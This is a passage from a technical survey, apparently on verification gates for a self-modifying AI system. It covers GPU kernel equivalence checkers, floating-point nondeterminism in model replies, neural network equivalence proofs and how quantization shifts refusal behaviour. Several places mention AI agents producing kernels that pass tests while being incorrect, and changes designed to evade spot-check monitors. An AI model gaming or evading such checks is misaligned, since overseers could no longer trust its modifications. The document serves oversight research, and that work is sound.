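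Vu and Tan identify four blind spots of differential testing, one of which is that random inputs almost never hit special values. For example, the operation hardshrink should return 0 for any input from −λ to λ and leave all other inputs unchanged. The version in the library attorch is wrong only for inputs of exactly λ or −λ, which it leaves unchanged, so with λ = 0.5 it returns 0.5 instead of 0 for an input of 0.5. Seven of the 82 bugs depend on special values like this.

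A result can also depend on something the test never varies. One summation kernel adds its partial sums to a memory cell without first setting the cell to 0. Unused memory often happens to contain zeros during tests, but in production the kernel returns the correct sum plus whatever the cell held before. Ten other bugs have similar causes, including memory layouts and settings that the tests kept constant.

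Tests check only a kernel's declared outputs, so they miss writes to other memory. Six bugs are of this kind. In the library flash-linear-attention, for example, one kernel always writes 4,096 results, even if the output has only 64 entries. Those 64 are correct, but the other 4,032 overwrite adjacent memory.

Another six fall within the tolerance. A kernel in the library FlagGems stores r = 1/√(v + c), where v is a variance and c a small constant, and later recomputes v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − c, but the kernel computes 1/r² + c, so its result is too large by 2c. A test that allows for ordinary rounding errors can miss this one. Lowering the tolerance would make the test reject correct kernels that add numbers in a different order.

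The remaining 52 bugs fall outside the four blind spots. Better tests would have exposed 40 of them, and most of the others involve races or reads outside the allocated memory. Vu and Tan also considered an ideal differential tester, with a suitable configuration for each bug, an independent reference and enough time to try every possible input. They judged bug by bug that it could find 47 bugs, made up of these 40 and the seven that depend on special values. In actual runs, Volta found nine. Most of its failures came from instructions it doesn't support. The comparison includes only bugs that Racer found, so it can't show which bugs Racer misses.

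Racer proved 1,698 of the kernels (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. It couldn't run another 499 (20.7%), in some cases because their memory addresses depended on the input values. Each proof applies to one set of tensor sizes, so a gate would need a separate proof for each set the server uses. The gate's reference would be the original model's kernel, including any bugs.

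### Checking one output for all inputs

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed differential testing. Its checker, Dirigo, found bugs in 600 of them (8.6%). This matters for self-modification because AI agents that optimize kernels against a test often produce code that is fast and passes the test but is incorrect.

Dirigo compares two programs at one output position for every possible input, whereas a differential test compares all their outputs for one input. Dirigo traces the position back to the inputs that can affect it and uses a solver to check whether any values of those inputs make the programs differ there. This is efficient because an error that only rare inputs expose tends to affect many output positions when it occurs.

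In one of the buggy programs, a loop stops one step early, so the kernel adds up only half of a column. Random inputs produce strongly negative sums, and the next operation, the GELU activation function, maps all strongly negative numbers to almost the same value, so the error nearly disappears. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the error never exceeded 0.0005, below the test's tolerance of 0.01. Dirigo's solver can find inputs with larger sums, which make the error obvious.

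Of the 600 bugs, 374 are violations of the rules for graphics processors, such as data races. Dirigo found the other 226 by comparing outputs, 218 of them at the first position it checked. The rarest bug affected about one position in a thousand, and Dirigo needed 1,289 checks to find it. Checking every position amounts to a full proof, which Dirigo completed for 1,646 programs. For some others, a full proof would take an estimated seven years. Spot checks work well for finding accidental mistakes, but a change designed to evade them could affect only a single position.

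Other checkers work on units larger than kernels. According to Vu and Tan, TensorRight proves that a rewritten graph of tensor operations computes the same thing as the original. TrainVerify compares a training program split across many processors with its single-device version. Both rely on the operations' written definitions, so a faulty kernel could still invalidate the result in practice.

| Checker | What it compares | What a proof covers |
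|---|---|---|
| TensorRight | Two graphs of tensor operations | The rewritten graph, if every kernel implements its operation correctly |
| TrainVerify | A distributed training program and its single-device version | The way the work is divided, under the same condition |
| Volta | The first thread block of two kernels | All inputs, at fixed tensor sizes |
| Racer | All thread blocks of two kernels or short series of kernels | All inputs, at fixed tensor sizes |
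| Dirigo | A PyTorch program and a version with custom kernels | All inputs, for each output position checked |

Language models can also help with the proofs. Vu and Tan describe ProofWright, a system in which language models write the annotations that a verification tool needs to prove a kernel's memory and thread safety. ProofWright can also prove that a kernel matches its PyTorch specification, but so far only for some kernels that process each tensor entry separately. An AI system might likewise write proofs for its own changes. This would be safe if the gate checked each proof with a program that the system can't modify, since a proof that passes such a check is valid whoever wrote it.

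### Why the order of addition matters

Processors store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in the 16-bit format BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The exact sum of 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

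Fast kernels get much of their speed by changing the order of additions. They split a long sum across threads and then combine the partial sums. Driscoll and colleagues point out that optimized kernels therefore almost never match their references bit for bit. They chose not to model rounding in Volta. A checker that required equal floating-point results would reject many good kernels, and proving a bound on the difference wouldn't help much because the worst-case error of a reordered sum is huge for contrived inputs. Volta treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, as do Racer and Dirigo.

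A proof over the real numbers therefore permits some changes that cause large errors in floating point. Computing (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> in floating point gives 0 instead of 0.1, as Thinking Machines shows. If a kernel added 10<sup>20</sup> to each of its outputs and then subtracted it again, its outputs would all be 0, but a checker that uses real numbers would accept it. Volta also treats conversion to a shorter number format as no change, so it would accept a kernel that cut its intermediate results from 32 to 16 bits. Differential tests easily catch errors as large as the first. A gate therefore needs a proof to exclude logical errors and a test to limit rounding error.

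Compilers reorganize arithmetic in the same way. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) show a compiler replacing (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is equal in exact arithmetic. They compiled three image classifiers with three common compilers on two kinds of processor. The compiled classifiers' outputs never matched the originals exactly, but the differences were smaller than a millionth, and the predicted labels agreed on all 100 randomly chosen images.

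By the margin rule, differences this small can change a label only when the top two logits are almost equal, which rarely happens with random inputs. The researchers therefore searched for near-ties in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found input patterns that change the predicted label after compilation. Nobody had tampered with these models or compilers. A gate that tested 100 random inputs would have accepted compilation as preserving every decision.

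### Different replies from an unchanged model

Rounding can change a model's replies even if nobody has modified the model. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. With greedy decoding, all 1,000 replies should have been identical, but the model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

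Thinking Machines found that such variation comes from changes in the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Many programmers blame threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that generate text normally add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, not on timing. When there are many requests, each core of the processor can compute whole sums on its own, but when there are few, the kernel splits each sum among several cores so that none are idle. Other users' traffic determines the batch size, so the variation looks random to any one user. A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for a request doesn't depend on the batch size.

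The type and number of processors also matter. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on 30 competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings, and the length of its reply to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The two models that answer directly had standard deviations in accuracy of less than 2 points on the same problems.

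Each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 percentage points, so 9 points correspond to about three problems. On a longer mathematics test, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point, although more than 90% of its replies diverged somewhere between settings. A gate that tests for a small drop in accuracy on 30 problems could therefore flag a change in batch size as damage to the model.

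Yuan and colleagues show one of these divergences in detail. In one setting, the model gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These probabilities correspond to logits that are 0.125 apart in the first setting and almost equal in the second. Neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in that range can remove a gap of 0.125 between two logits.

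How often this happens depends on how common near-ties are. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million token positions from three models. The gap was usually large, but it was less than 0.1 at about 1% of positions. When the models ran in BF16, switching to another type of graphics processor changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

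For a rough estimate from these numbers, suppose a switch changes every gap by 0.06, and 0.6% of the gaps are smaller than that. Half of the changes widen the gap instead of closing it, so about 0.3% of tokens change. About 59% of 300-token replies would then diverge (1 − 0.997<sup>300</sup>). Cooper and colleagues found that 31% to 100% of replies differed between at least two of three processor types, depending on the model and the test. They also found that gaps below 0.1 are spread fairly evenly, so making the calculation ten times more precise cuts the number of changed tokens by a factor of ten, but only exact agreement removes them all.

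### Making replies repeatable

With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' replies were identical. These kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so they can't switch to a different order when there are few requests. In a speed test with a smaller model, a set of requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first version of the kernels, and 42 with a better attention kernel.

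The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted this approach. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. The mode also slows down users who don't need it. With 11 requests running, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in its normal mode, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a repeatable reply.

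LLM-42 keeps the ordinary kernels and checks the tokens afterwards. The server first generates tokens in the usual fast way, then runs the model again on a block of fixed size, such as 64 tokens from each of eight requests. Most kernels add in the same order whenever their inputs have the same shape, so fixing the block size ensures that the second run always gives the same result. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, where it takes the second run's token, discards the rest, and continues generating. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast run, which could otherwise affect later tokens.

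The procedure resembles speculative sampling, except that the same model generates and checks the draft, so mismatches are rare. Even when every request required a repeatable reply, the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. When one request in 11 required a repeatable reply, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

LLM-42 makes replies repeatable only on one type of graphics processor. Different types use different kernels, and their specialized matrix units round in ways that Nvidia doesn't document. Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem with LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but does all calculations in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of replies then diverged across the settings they tested, and the model needed 34% less memory than with 32-bit weights. The order of addition still varies, so LayerCast makes flipped tokens rare but can't rule them out.

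ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, also fixes the order. It derives the order from the matrix sizes alone and avoids the specialized matrix units. In seven test cases, its matrix multiplications returned the same bits on three generations of Nvidia processors. In tests covering three complete models and four problem sets, the replies to only one problem differed between processors. The researchers traced that difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't yet replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

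### When a model fails a test against itself

A gate has to run the original and the candidate with the same batch size, processor type and software, because otherwise even an unmodified model can fail a bitwise comparison with itself. The prompts must also be identical, which is easy to get wrong. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so Cooper and colleagues saw up to 37.6% of replies diverge between runs on different days that otherwise agreed completely.

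Controlling the conditions isn't enough to guarantee identical bits if the candidate's new kernel changes the order of addition, as most fast kernels do. A strict bitwise gate would reject such a kernel even if Volta or Racer had proved it equivalent, though the gate would still accept a change that only moved data through memory more efficiently. The gate's designers could also make the order of addition part of the specification, as ReproFuse does. The system could then optimize everything else, and the gate could require identical bits, but the system would lose the speed gained by choosing the best order for each processor and batch size.

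A more permissive gate could combine an equivalence proof over the real numbers with a numerical tolerance. Its designers would set the tolerance by measuring how much the original model's logits vary across the batch sizes and processors it already runs on. A candidate that stayed within that range in tests would differ from the original no more than the original's own runs differ from each other. This is a reasonable standard for rounding error, but the tests cover only sampled inputs, and the proof doesn't limit the rounding error on other inputs.

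The original model's own outputs can also vary between processors, so the safety tests behind its approval may have missed some of its behavior. If the first tokens of a refusal and of a harmful answer are almost equally likely for some prompt, the approved model might refuse on one processor and comply on another, and a test run on only one of them would record only one of these replies. The experiments on rounding mostly used mathematics, science questions and ordinary chat, and none measured how often a model switches between refusing and complying.

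## Proving that a compressed network stays close to the original

Kernel checkers such as Volta can prove two programs equivalent when both compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Quantization, pruning and distillation usually change the function, so a proof can show at most that the compressed model stays close to the original. If the proof covered every prompt, a gate could accept the compressed model without relying on tests on sampled prompts.

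Verifiers that check whether two networks stay close exist for small networks. Exact verifiers often need more than half an hour on hundreds of processors to compare two classifiers with 200 neurons each. Faster methods can handle about 10,000 neurons if only a few inputs vary. All of these methods are designed for simpler architectures than the transformers behind language models.

### Why equivalence is hard to prove

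A verifier receives two networks, a definition of equivalence (ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence) and a region of inputs. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels at each pixel. The verifier proves that the networks are equivalent throughout the region, returns a counterexample (an input on which they are not equivalent), or runs out of time.

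Most of these verifiers handle networks of ReLU neurons. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, each network is a linear function, and comparing two linear functions is easy. But if k neurons across the two networks can be in either state, there are up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations. Two small digit classifiers with 84 ReLU neurons between them have up to 2<sup>84</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Most of these combinations never occur, but the verifier has to rule them out.

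*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proves that deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A counterexample to equivalence is easy to check by running both networks on it, but there is no known short proof of equivalence in general. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time. The proof starts from an older NP-complete problem, deciding whether any input makes a given network meet a given specification. It pairs the network with a copy that has extra neurons encoding the specification, so that the two outputs differ by ε or more exactly when such an input exists. A polynomial-time equivalence checker would therefore also solve the older problem in polynomial time.

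Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. Both results are about the worst case. The faster methods take advantage of the close resemblance between a compressed network and its original.

Verifiers also tend to analyze networks as if they computed with real numbers, while deployed networks use floating point, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. A gate would therefore have to handle rounding separately, as it does for kernels.

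### Searching for a counterexample

The most direct method is to have a general-purpose solver search for a counterexample. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write each network as a logical formula. A ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output h becomes the condition "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0". Both formulas use the same input variables, and a further condition requires the outputs to violate the chosen definition of equivalence. If the solver proves that the conditions contradict each other, no counterexample exists, so the networks are equivalent. If it instead finds values that satisfy all the conditions, the input values are a counterexample.

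Mixed-integer programming replaces the "either-or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the neuron:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. MILPEquiv, which uses this encoding, could compare the two digit classifiers with 84 neurons. It can also compute how far the region around an image can grow before equivalence fails.

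Many verification tools accept only one network at a time. Cordeiro and colleagues list this among the limits of VNN-LIB, the field's standard format for verification problems. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) solve this by merging the original and compressed networks into one, with a last layer that subtracts one output from the other.

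Geometric path enumeration sends a whole set of inputs through the original and then through the candidate, and splits the set wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Similar networks cause extra work. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 0.5) in the original and ReLU(1.02x − 0.5) in the candidate. The original's neuron switches on at 0.5 and the candidate's at about 0.49, so the verifier has to examine the narrow range between them separately, and ranges this narrow can cause numerical errors in the solver. The exact version took about 15 hours on nine benchmark problems. A version that first approximates the ReLUs, and splits the set only when the approximation is too coarse to give an answer, took 41 minutes.

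Counterexamples can also help improve the candidate. CEG4N, a method by Matos and colleagues, searches for the fewest bits that reproduce the original's answers on every counterexample found so far, then runs the verifier again. Mo and colleagues retrain a compressed network toward the original until the largest possible difference falls within a limit. A self-modifying system could repeat such a loop any number of times if the verifier were sound, because any candidate that passed would come with a proof. If the gate only tested a fixed sample of inputs, the loop could produce a candidate that matches the original only on that sample.

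### Tracking the difference directly

Bounding each network's outputs separately and then comparing the bounds loses most of the information about how the outputs differ, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. Suppose the original computes ReLU(x), the candidate computes ReLU(1.02x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The original's output lies in [0, 1] and the candidate's in [0, 1.02]. From these ranges alone, the candidate's output minus the original's could be anywhere in [−1, 1.02].

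Differential verification tracks the difference between the two neurons directly. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.02x. After it, the difference is 0 if x is negative, because both neurons are off, and still 0.02x if x is positive, because both are on. The difference therefore lies in [0, 0.02], a range about 100 times narrower.

The same idea works layer by layer. If the original's layer computes Wx + b and the candidate's computes W′x′ + b′, the difference between the results is

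W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms are the difference this layer adds. Quantization changes each weight only slightly, so W′ − W is small and the bounds stay tight.

The difference between the two networks after a ReLU always lies between 0 and their difference before it. In the example, this rule alone gives the verifier a range of [−0.02, 0.02]. If that range is too wide, the verifier splits the region at x = 0 and treats the halves separately, which gives the exact answer.

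ReluDiff introduced this method in 2020, and NeuroDiff soon tightened its bounds for the ReLU. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, represents the possible differences as zonotopes, which are sets described by a center and a list of directions, each with a limited range. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks.

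All these tools need to match each neuron with its counterpart in the other network. If pruning has removed some neurons, a verifier can put zeros in their places. A distilled model often has a different number of layers and entirely different weights. Little then cancels between the two networks, so a gate would have to use a slower method that doesn't rely on matching neurons.

Differential verification also doesn't help with top-1 equivalence. By the margin rule, a bound on how much the logits change guarantees the same top choice only where the original's lead is more than twice that bound. A large region nearly always contains inputs where the original's top two classes are almost tied, and even slight pruning changes the label of some of them. Teuber and colleagues conclude that top-1 equivalence usually can't be proved over a large region because it doesn't hold there.

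"Revisiting Differential Verification: Equivalence Verification with Confidence" proposes requiring the same label only where the original network is confident. If the original gives its top class a probability of at least c, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). At c = 99% the lead is at least 4.6, so the label stays the same as long as every logit moves by less than 2.3. With this definition, VeryDiff settled more than four times as many test questions as α,β-CROWN. The definition has a weakness for a gate, however, because it leaves out borderline cases. If the original refuses a request with a probability of only 60%, the compressed network could comply every time and still pass.

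### Quantized networks

Fully quantized networks are harder to verify because they also round the values passed between neurons. The output of an 8-bit neuron is a step function with up to 256 levels, while a ReLU has two straight pieces. Fixing every ReLU as on or off doesn't make the problem easy, because the solver still has to work with whole numbers.

QEBVerif first bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs, then uses mixed-integer programming for the cases the bounds don't settle. It checks only the output for the predicted class and uses a simpler quantization scheme than real software does. *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents EQEV, which checks all outputs and handles PyTorch's standard 8-bit quantization. It encodes rounding by requiring the rounded value to be a whole number within 0.5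 of the unrounded value.

EQEV divides each problem among 336 processors. For each output, it creates one subproblem to check whether the candidate's value can be too high and another to check whether it can be too low. It then divides the unsolved subproblems according to the range of the candidate's output. Splitting on the states of individual neurons works poorly because nine neurons already give 512 subproblems, more than there are processors.

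Huang and colleagues tested digit classifiers on regions around 100 images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The largest classifier had two layers of 100 neurons. With pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels and a tolerance of ε = 1.7, EQEV settled 65 of the 100 cases for this network, by proof or counterexample. With changes of up to 12 levels and a tolerance of 2.3, it settled 3 of the 100.

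These tolerances were deliberately hard to prove because they are close to the true maximum difference. For a network with one layer of 100 neurons, EQEV proved all 100 cases in 44 minutes at a tolerance of 3 and changes of up to 4 levels. But a tolerance of 3 guarantees the same label only if that label's score leads by more than 6, so such a proof can be too weak to show that the classifier's decisions stay the same.

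For a rough comparison, QEBVerif ran on 20 threads on a network of the same shape. Nearly every case it settled needed only the initial bounds, which took less than five seconds, and most of the others timed out. The two tools used different weights and quantization schemes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is faster on the same problem.

### From small regions to all inputs

Proofs for regions around 100 test images cover almost none of the images a classifier could receive, so Huang and colleagues also ran EQEV on the entire input space. Even at a tolerance of 20, it found counterexamples to equivalence for three of the four networks in two to nine minutes. For the fourth, it was inconclusive at 20 but refuted equivalence at 1.7.

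According to the researchers, PyTorch chooses its rounding scales to suit the training images, so quantization preserves the network's behavior only near such images. The counterexamples may look like random noise, so they hardly matter for a camera that never captures such noise. Unusual inputs matter more for a public language model, because its users can type anything, including strings of characters that don't appear in ordinary text.

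Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, guarantee that every input gets the original network's label by correcting the quantized network while it runs. Before deployment, their system, CoMPAQt, computes an upper bound for each class on the quantized network's lead on inputs where the two networks give different labels. If the quantized network's lead on a new input exceeds the bound, its label must match the original's. Otherwise, CoMPAQt runs a more precise version, going from 8 to 12 to 16 bits and finally to the original itself.

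The networks either had two layers of 50 neurons or were small convolutional networks, and the solver had a time limit of 90 minutes. The solver's bounds were often loose. The 8-bit version of one digit classifier gave the same label as the original on 98.7% of the test images, but CoMPAQt could guarantee this for only 14% of them. Across all the networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen quantized after training, the average share of test inputs with a guarantee was 55% at 8 bits, 90% at 12 bits and 99% at 16 bits.

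Even so, CoMPAQt reduced the computation needed for multiplications by a factor of 3.8 on average. It also saves power, but not memory, because the more precise versions have to remain available.

A test with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, shows why occasional mismatches matter. The system repeatedly reads the positions and speeds of two aircraft and advises one of them whether and how to turn. In 10,000 simulated five-minute encounters, aircraft guided by ordinary 8-bit networks followed paths that differed from the original's by nearly 14 miles on average. With CoMPAQt there was no difference. Each decision affects what the network receives next, so one different turn can change the rest of the flight, much as one different token can change the rest of a reply.

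Like speculative sampling, CoMPAQt relies mainly on a model that needs less compute. But speculative sampling runs the large model on every draft, while CoMPAQt often doesn't run the original network at all, which is possible only because the solver has analyzed both networks beforehand.

### Certificates that allow exceptions

A worst-case proof fails if a single input in the region violates the tolerance. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax this requirement by certifying that the outputs differ by at most ε on a stated share of the region, such as 99.99%. They call this share a confidence level, but it measures the proportion of inputs covered, not the probability that the certificate is correct. The certificate is proved mathematically, whereas a bound from random testing could fail because of an unlucky sample.

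SimCert uses differential verification to find two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks' outputs from below and above. It then applies Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of these functions, to bound the probability that they exceed ε. An earlier method, PROVEN, applied Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only their range. Because compression usually causes small and fairly uniform differences, the variance is low and Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound.

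In the paper's example, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within the tolerance of 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. Both figures are cautious, since the actual share is at least about 78%. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one is below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56.

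The largest networks in the tests classified small color photographs and had five layers of 2,048 neurons and roughly 20 million weights. Only 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 15% pruning, NeuroDiff could prove that the network stayed within the tolerance of ε = 0.12 for every change of up to 0.37. SimCert certified changes of up to 0.44 for 99.99% of inputs. Giving up the guarantee for 0.01% of inputs extended the range by 19%.

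That 0.01% can span most of the region's width in every dimension. With 30 values varying independently, a cube whose sides are 73% as long as the region's takes up less than 0.01% of the volume (0.73<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.00008), so the certificate would allow the candidate to violate the tolerance everywhere in that cube. The certificate also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the region, which is not true of real images and even less true of an attacker's inputs. It suits a device exposed to random noise, but a gate that has to guard against deliberate misuse needs a proof that covers the whole region.

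### Reusing the original's safety proof

Sometimes the original network already has a proof of a safety property. For example, one of the standard properties for ACAS Xu is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A compressed network could satisfy this rule even if many of its outputs had changed, so proving equivalence may be unnecessary.

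*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) speeds up the proof for the compressed network by reusing parts of the proof for the original. To prove a property, a solver assumes that some input violates it and tries the possible on-off states of the neurons until every combination has led to a contradiction. MUC-G4 finds the smallest set of states that causes each contradiction. For instance, if neuron 1 being off is enough to cause a contradiction, the states of neurons 2 and 3 don't matter. The solver first checks whether these sets still cause contradictions in the compressed network. Each set that does rules out every combination containing it, so the solver only needs to search the rest.

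On quantized ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons, all of the old contradictions remained valid in 17% of the cases, and at least 95% of them did in another 77%. The new proofs took about a fourteenth of the time on average. Pruning invalidated more contradictions. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small digit classifiers, fewer than 20% of the contradictions still held in about a sixth of the cases. The average speedup was 9.2, but three of the searches took much longer than starting from scratch.

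A proof of this kind establishes only the property it covers. It also requires a formal statement of that property and a completed proof that the original network has it, and neither exists for a language model's refusals.

### The distance to language models

| Tool | Network size in the tests | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILPEquiv | 84 neurons in both networks together | A region around one image | Sound proof or counterexample |
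| EQEV | Two layers of 100 neurons | Changes of up to 12 brightness levels, or all inputs | Sound proof of ε-equivalence or counterexample |
| MUC-G4 | 300 neurons | The region named in the property | Sound proof of one property or counterexample |
| CoMPAQt | Two layers of 50 neurons | All inputs | The original's label, sometimes by running the original |
| NeuroDiff | Five layers of 2,048 neurons | Changes to 30 pixels | Sound proof of ε-equivalence |
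| SimCert | Five layers of 2,048 neurons | Changes to 30 pixels | ε-equivalence on a stated share of inputs |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 32 feed-forward blocks with 14,336 hidden neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. That is more than 2,000 times as many neurons as in EQEV's largest network. The model evaluates all of them for every token, so a 1,000-token prompt involves about 459 million neuron outputs. Even SimCert's largest networks have about a four-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B.

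More computing power alone wouldn't extend these proofs to transformers, because transformers use operations that the encodings can't express. Attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, whereas the linear encodings allow only multiplication by fixed weights. The softmax inside attention needs exponentials, which most logical solvers can't handle, according to Eleftheriadis and colleagues. Digit classifiers avoid this problem because their softmax comes at the end and doesn't change which class scores highest. A verifier could enclose each of these operations between straight lines, as it does for the ReLU, but the errors grow from layer to layer. Li, Song and Li leave transformers to future work.

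Proofs that cover a small region of inputs are also less useful for text than for images. Slightly brightening a pixel gives another valid image, but slightly changing a token's vector usually gives a vector that matches no token. A proof for a small region around a prompt's vectors may therefore cover only that prompt, and a region large enough to include other prompts consists almost entirely of vectors that no text produces. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful inputs and their numerical form the embedding gap.

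The alternative is to list the prompts one by one. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 1.5 million ways to replace one token in a ten-token prompt. A gate could run both models on all of these, which would be a proof for that set if the runs were repeatable. But replacing two tokens gives about a trillion prompts.

Longer replies also give a verifier more texts to check. Even under greedy decoding, it has to compare the models on every partial reply as well as on each prompt. Under sampling, almost any continuation is possible, so there are many more partial replies to compare.

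Finally, no formula defines a harmful reply. The ACAS Xu rule is easy to write down because distance, direction and speed are numbers that the network receives as inputs. Whether the instructions in a reply are dangerous depends on what they mean and what someone could do with them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that even the set of realistic inputs usually has no precise definition, so specifications often use small regions around the training examples instead.

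A proof that all outputs are the same would avoid the need to define harm. But compression changes some outputs, so the gate needs a way to determine which changes matter for safety. It could use a separate model to label replies as harmful or harmless, and require the original and compressed networks' replies to receive the same labels. Even a complete proof would then depend on whether those labels are correct.

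## What quantization does to safety behavior

No verifier can yet prove that a quantized language model stays close to its original, so the evidence comes from running both on the same prompts. In these tests, storing the weights in 8 bits usually changes the refusal rate little. Storing them in 4 bits makes some models refuse fewer harmful requests and others refuse more. Neither the number of bits nor an ordinary quality test predicts which will happen, so a gate would have to test the safety-relevant behavior of every quantized candidate.

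### Rounding weights to a grid

A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 points on a grid. A small group of neighboring weights, often 64, shares one grid. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the points evenly from the smallest weight in the group to the largest.

Suppose a group has only four weights: −0.30, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.45. They span 0.75, and 16 grid points have 15 gaps, so the step is 0.05. The first and last weights are already on the grid, and the other two round to 0.05 and 0.10. The file stores each weight's position on the grid (0, 7, 8 and 15), along with the step and the starting point. If the step and starting point take 16 bits each, a group of 64 weights needs 4.5 bits per weight.

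One large weight makes the whole group less precise. If the last weight were 2.70 instead of 0.45, the step would be 0.2, and both 0.07 and 0.12 would round to 0.10.

GPTQ and AWQ can write the same file format, but they choose the values using sample texts, called calibration data. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to offset the error so far. Suppose the second and third inputs in the example are always equal, so only the sum of their weights matters. The exact sum is 0.19, and round-to-nearest gives 0.15. GPTQ would round 0.07 to 0.05, add the missing 0.02 to the next weight and round the resulting 0.14 to 0.15, for a sum of 0.20.

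AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs. It might double a weight of 0.07 to 0.14 before rounding and halve the matching input. The rounded value of 0.15 then acts like a weight of 0.075, so the error shrinks from 0.02 to 0.005.

The k-quants are a family of formats from llama.cpp, a program that runs models on personal computers and stores them in GGUF files. They quantize the scales as well as the weights, and some give extra bits to the matrices where errors do the most damage. The popular format Q4_K_M stores most weights in 4 bits and averages about 5 bits per weight.

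### Answers that flip while accuracy stays flat

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan et al., 2024) compared many quantized models with their originals. Accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original's, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Larger models had fewer of these changes, although even Llama 2 70B changed 3–8% of its answers at 4 bits.

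The margin rule suggests that most flips happen where the original model's top two choices were nearly tied. In line with this, *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantization reduced confidence most on questions where the original model was already unsure.

Like flip counts, measures of the distance between two models' probabilities don't show whether a model has become more or less safe. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), one such measure, KL divergence, tracks how many answers change but not in which direction. To find the direction, one needs to measure the shift.

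### Two shifts in opposite directions

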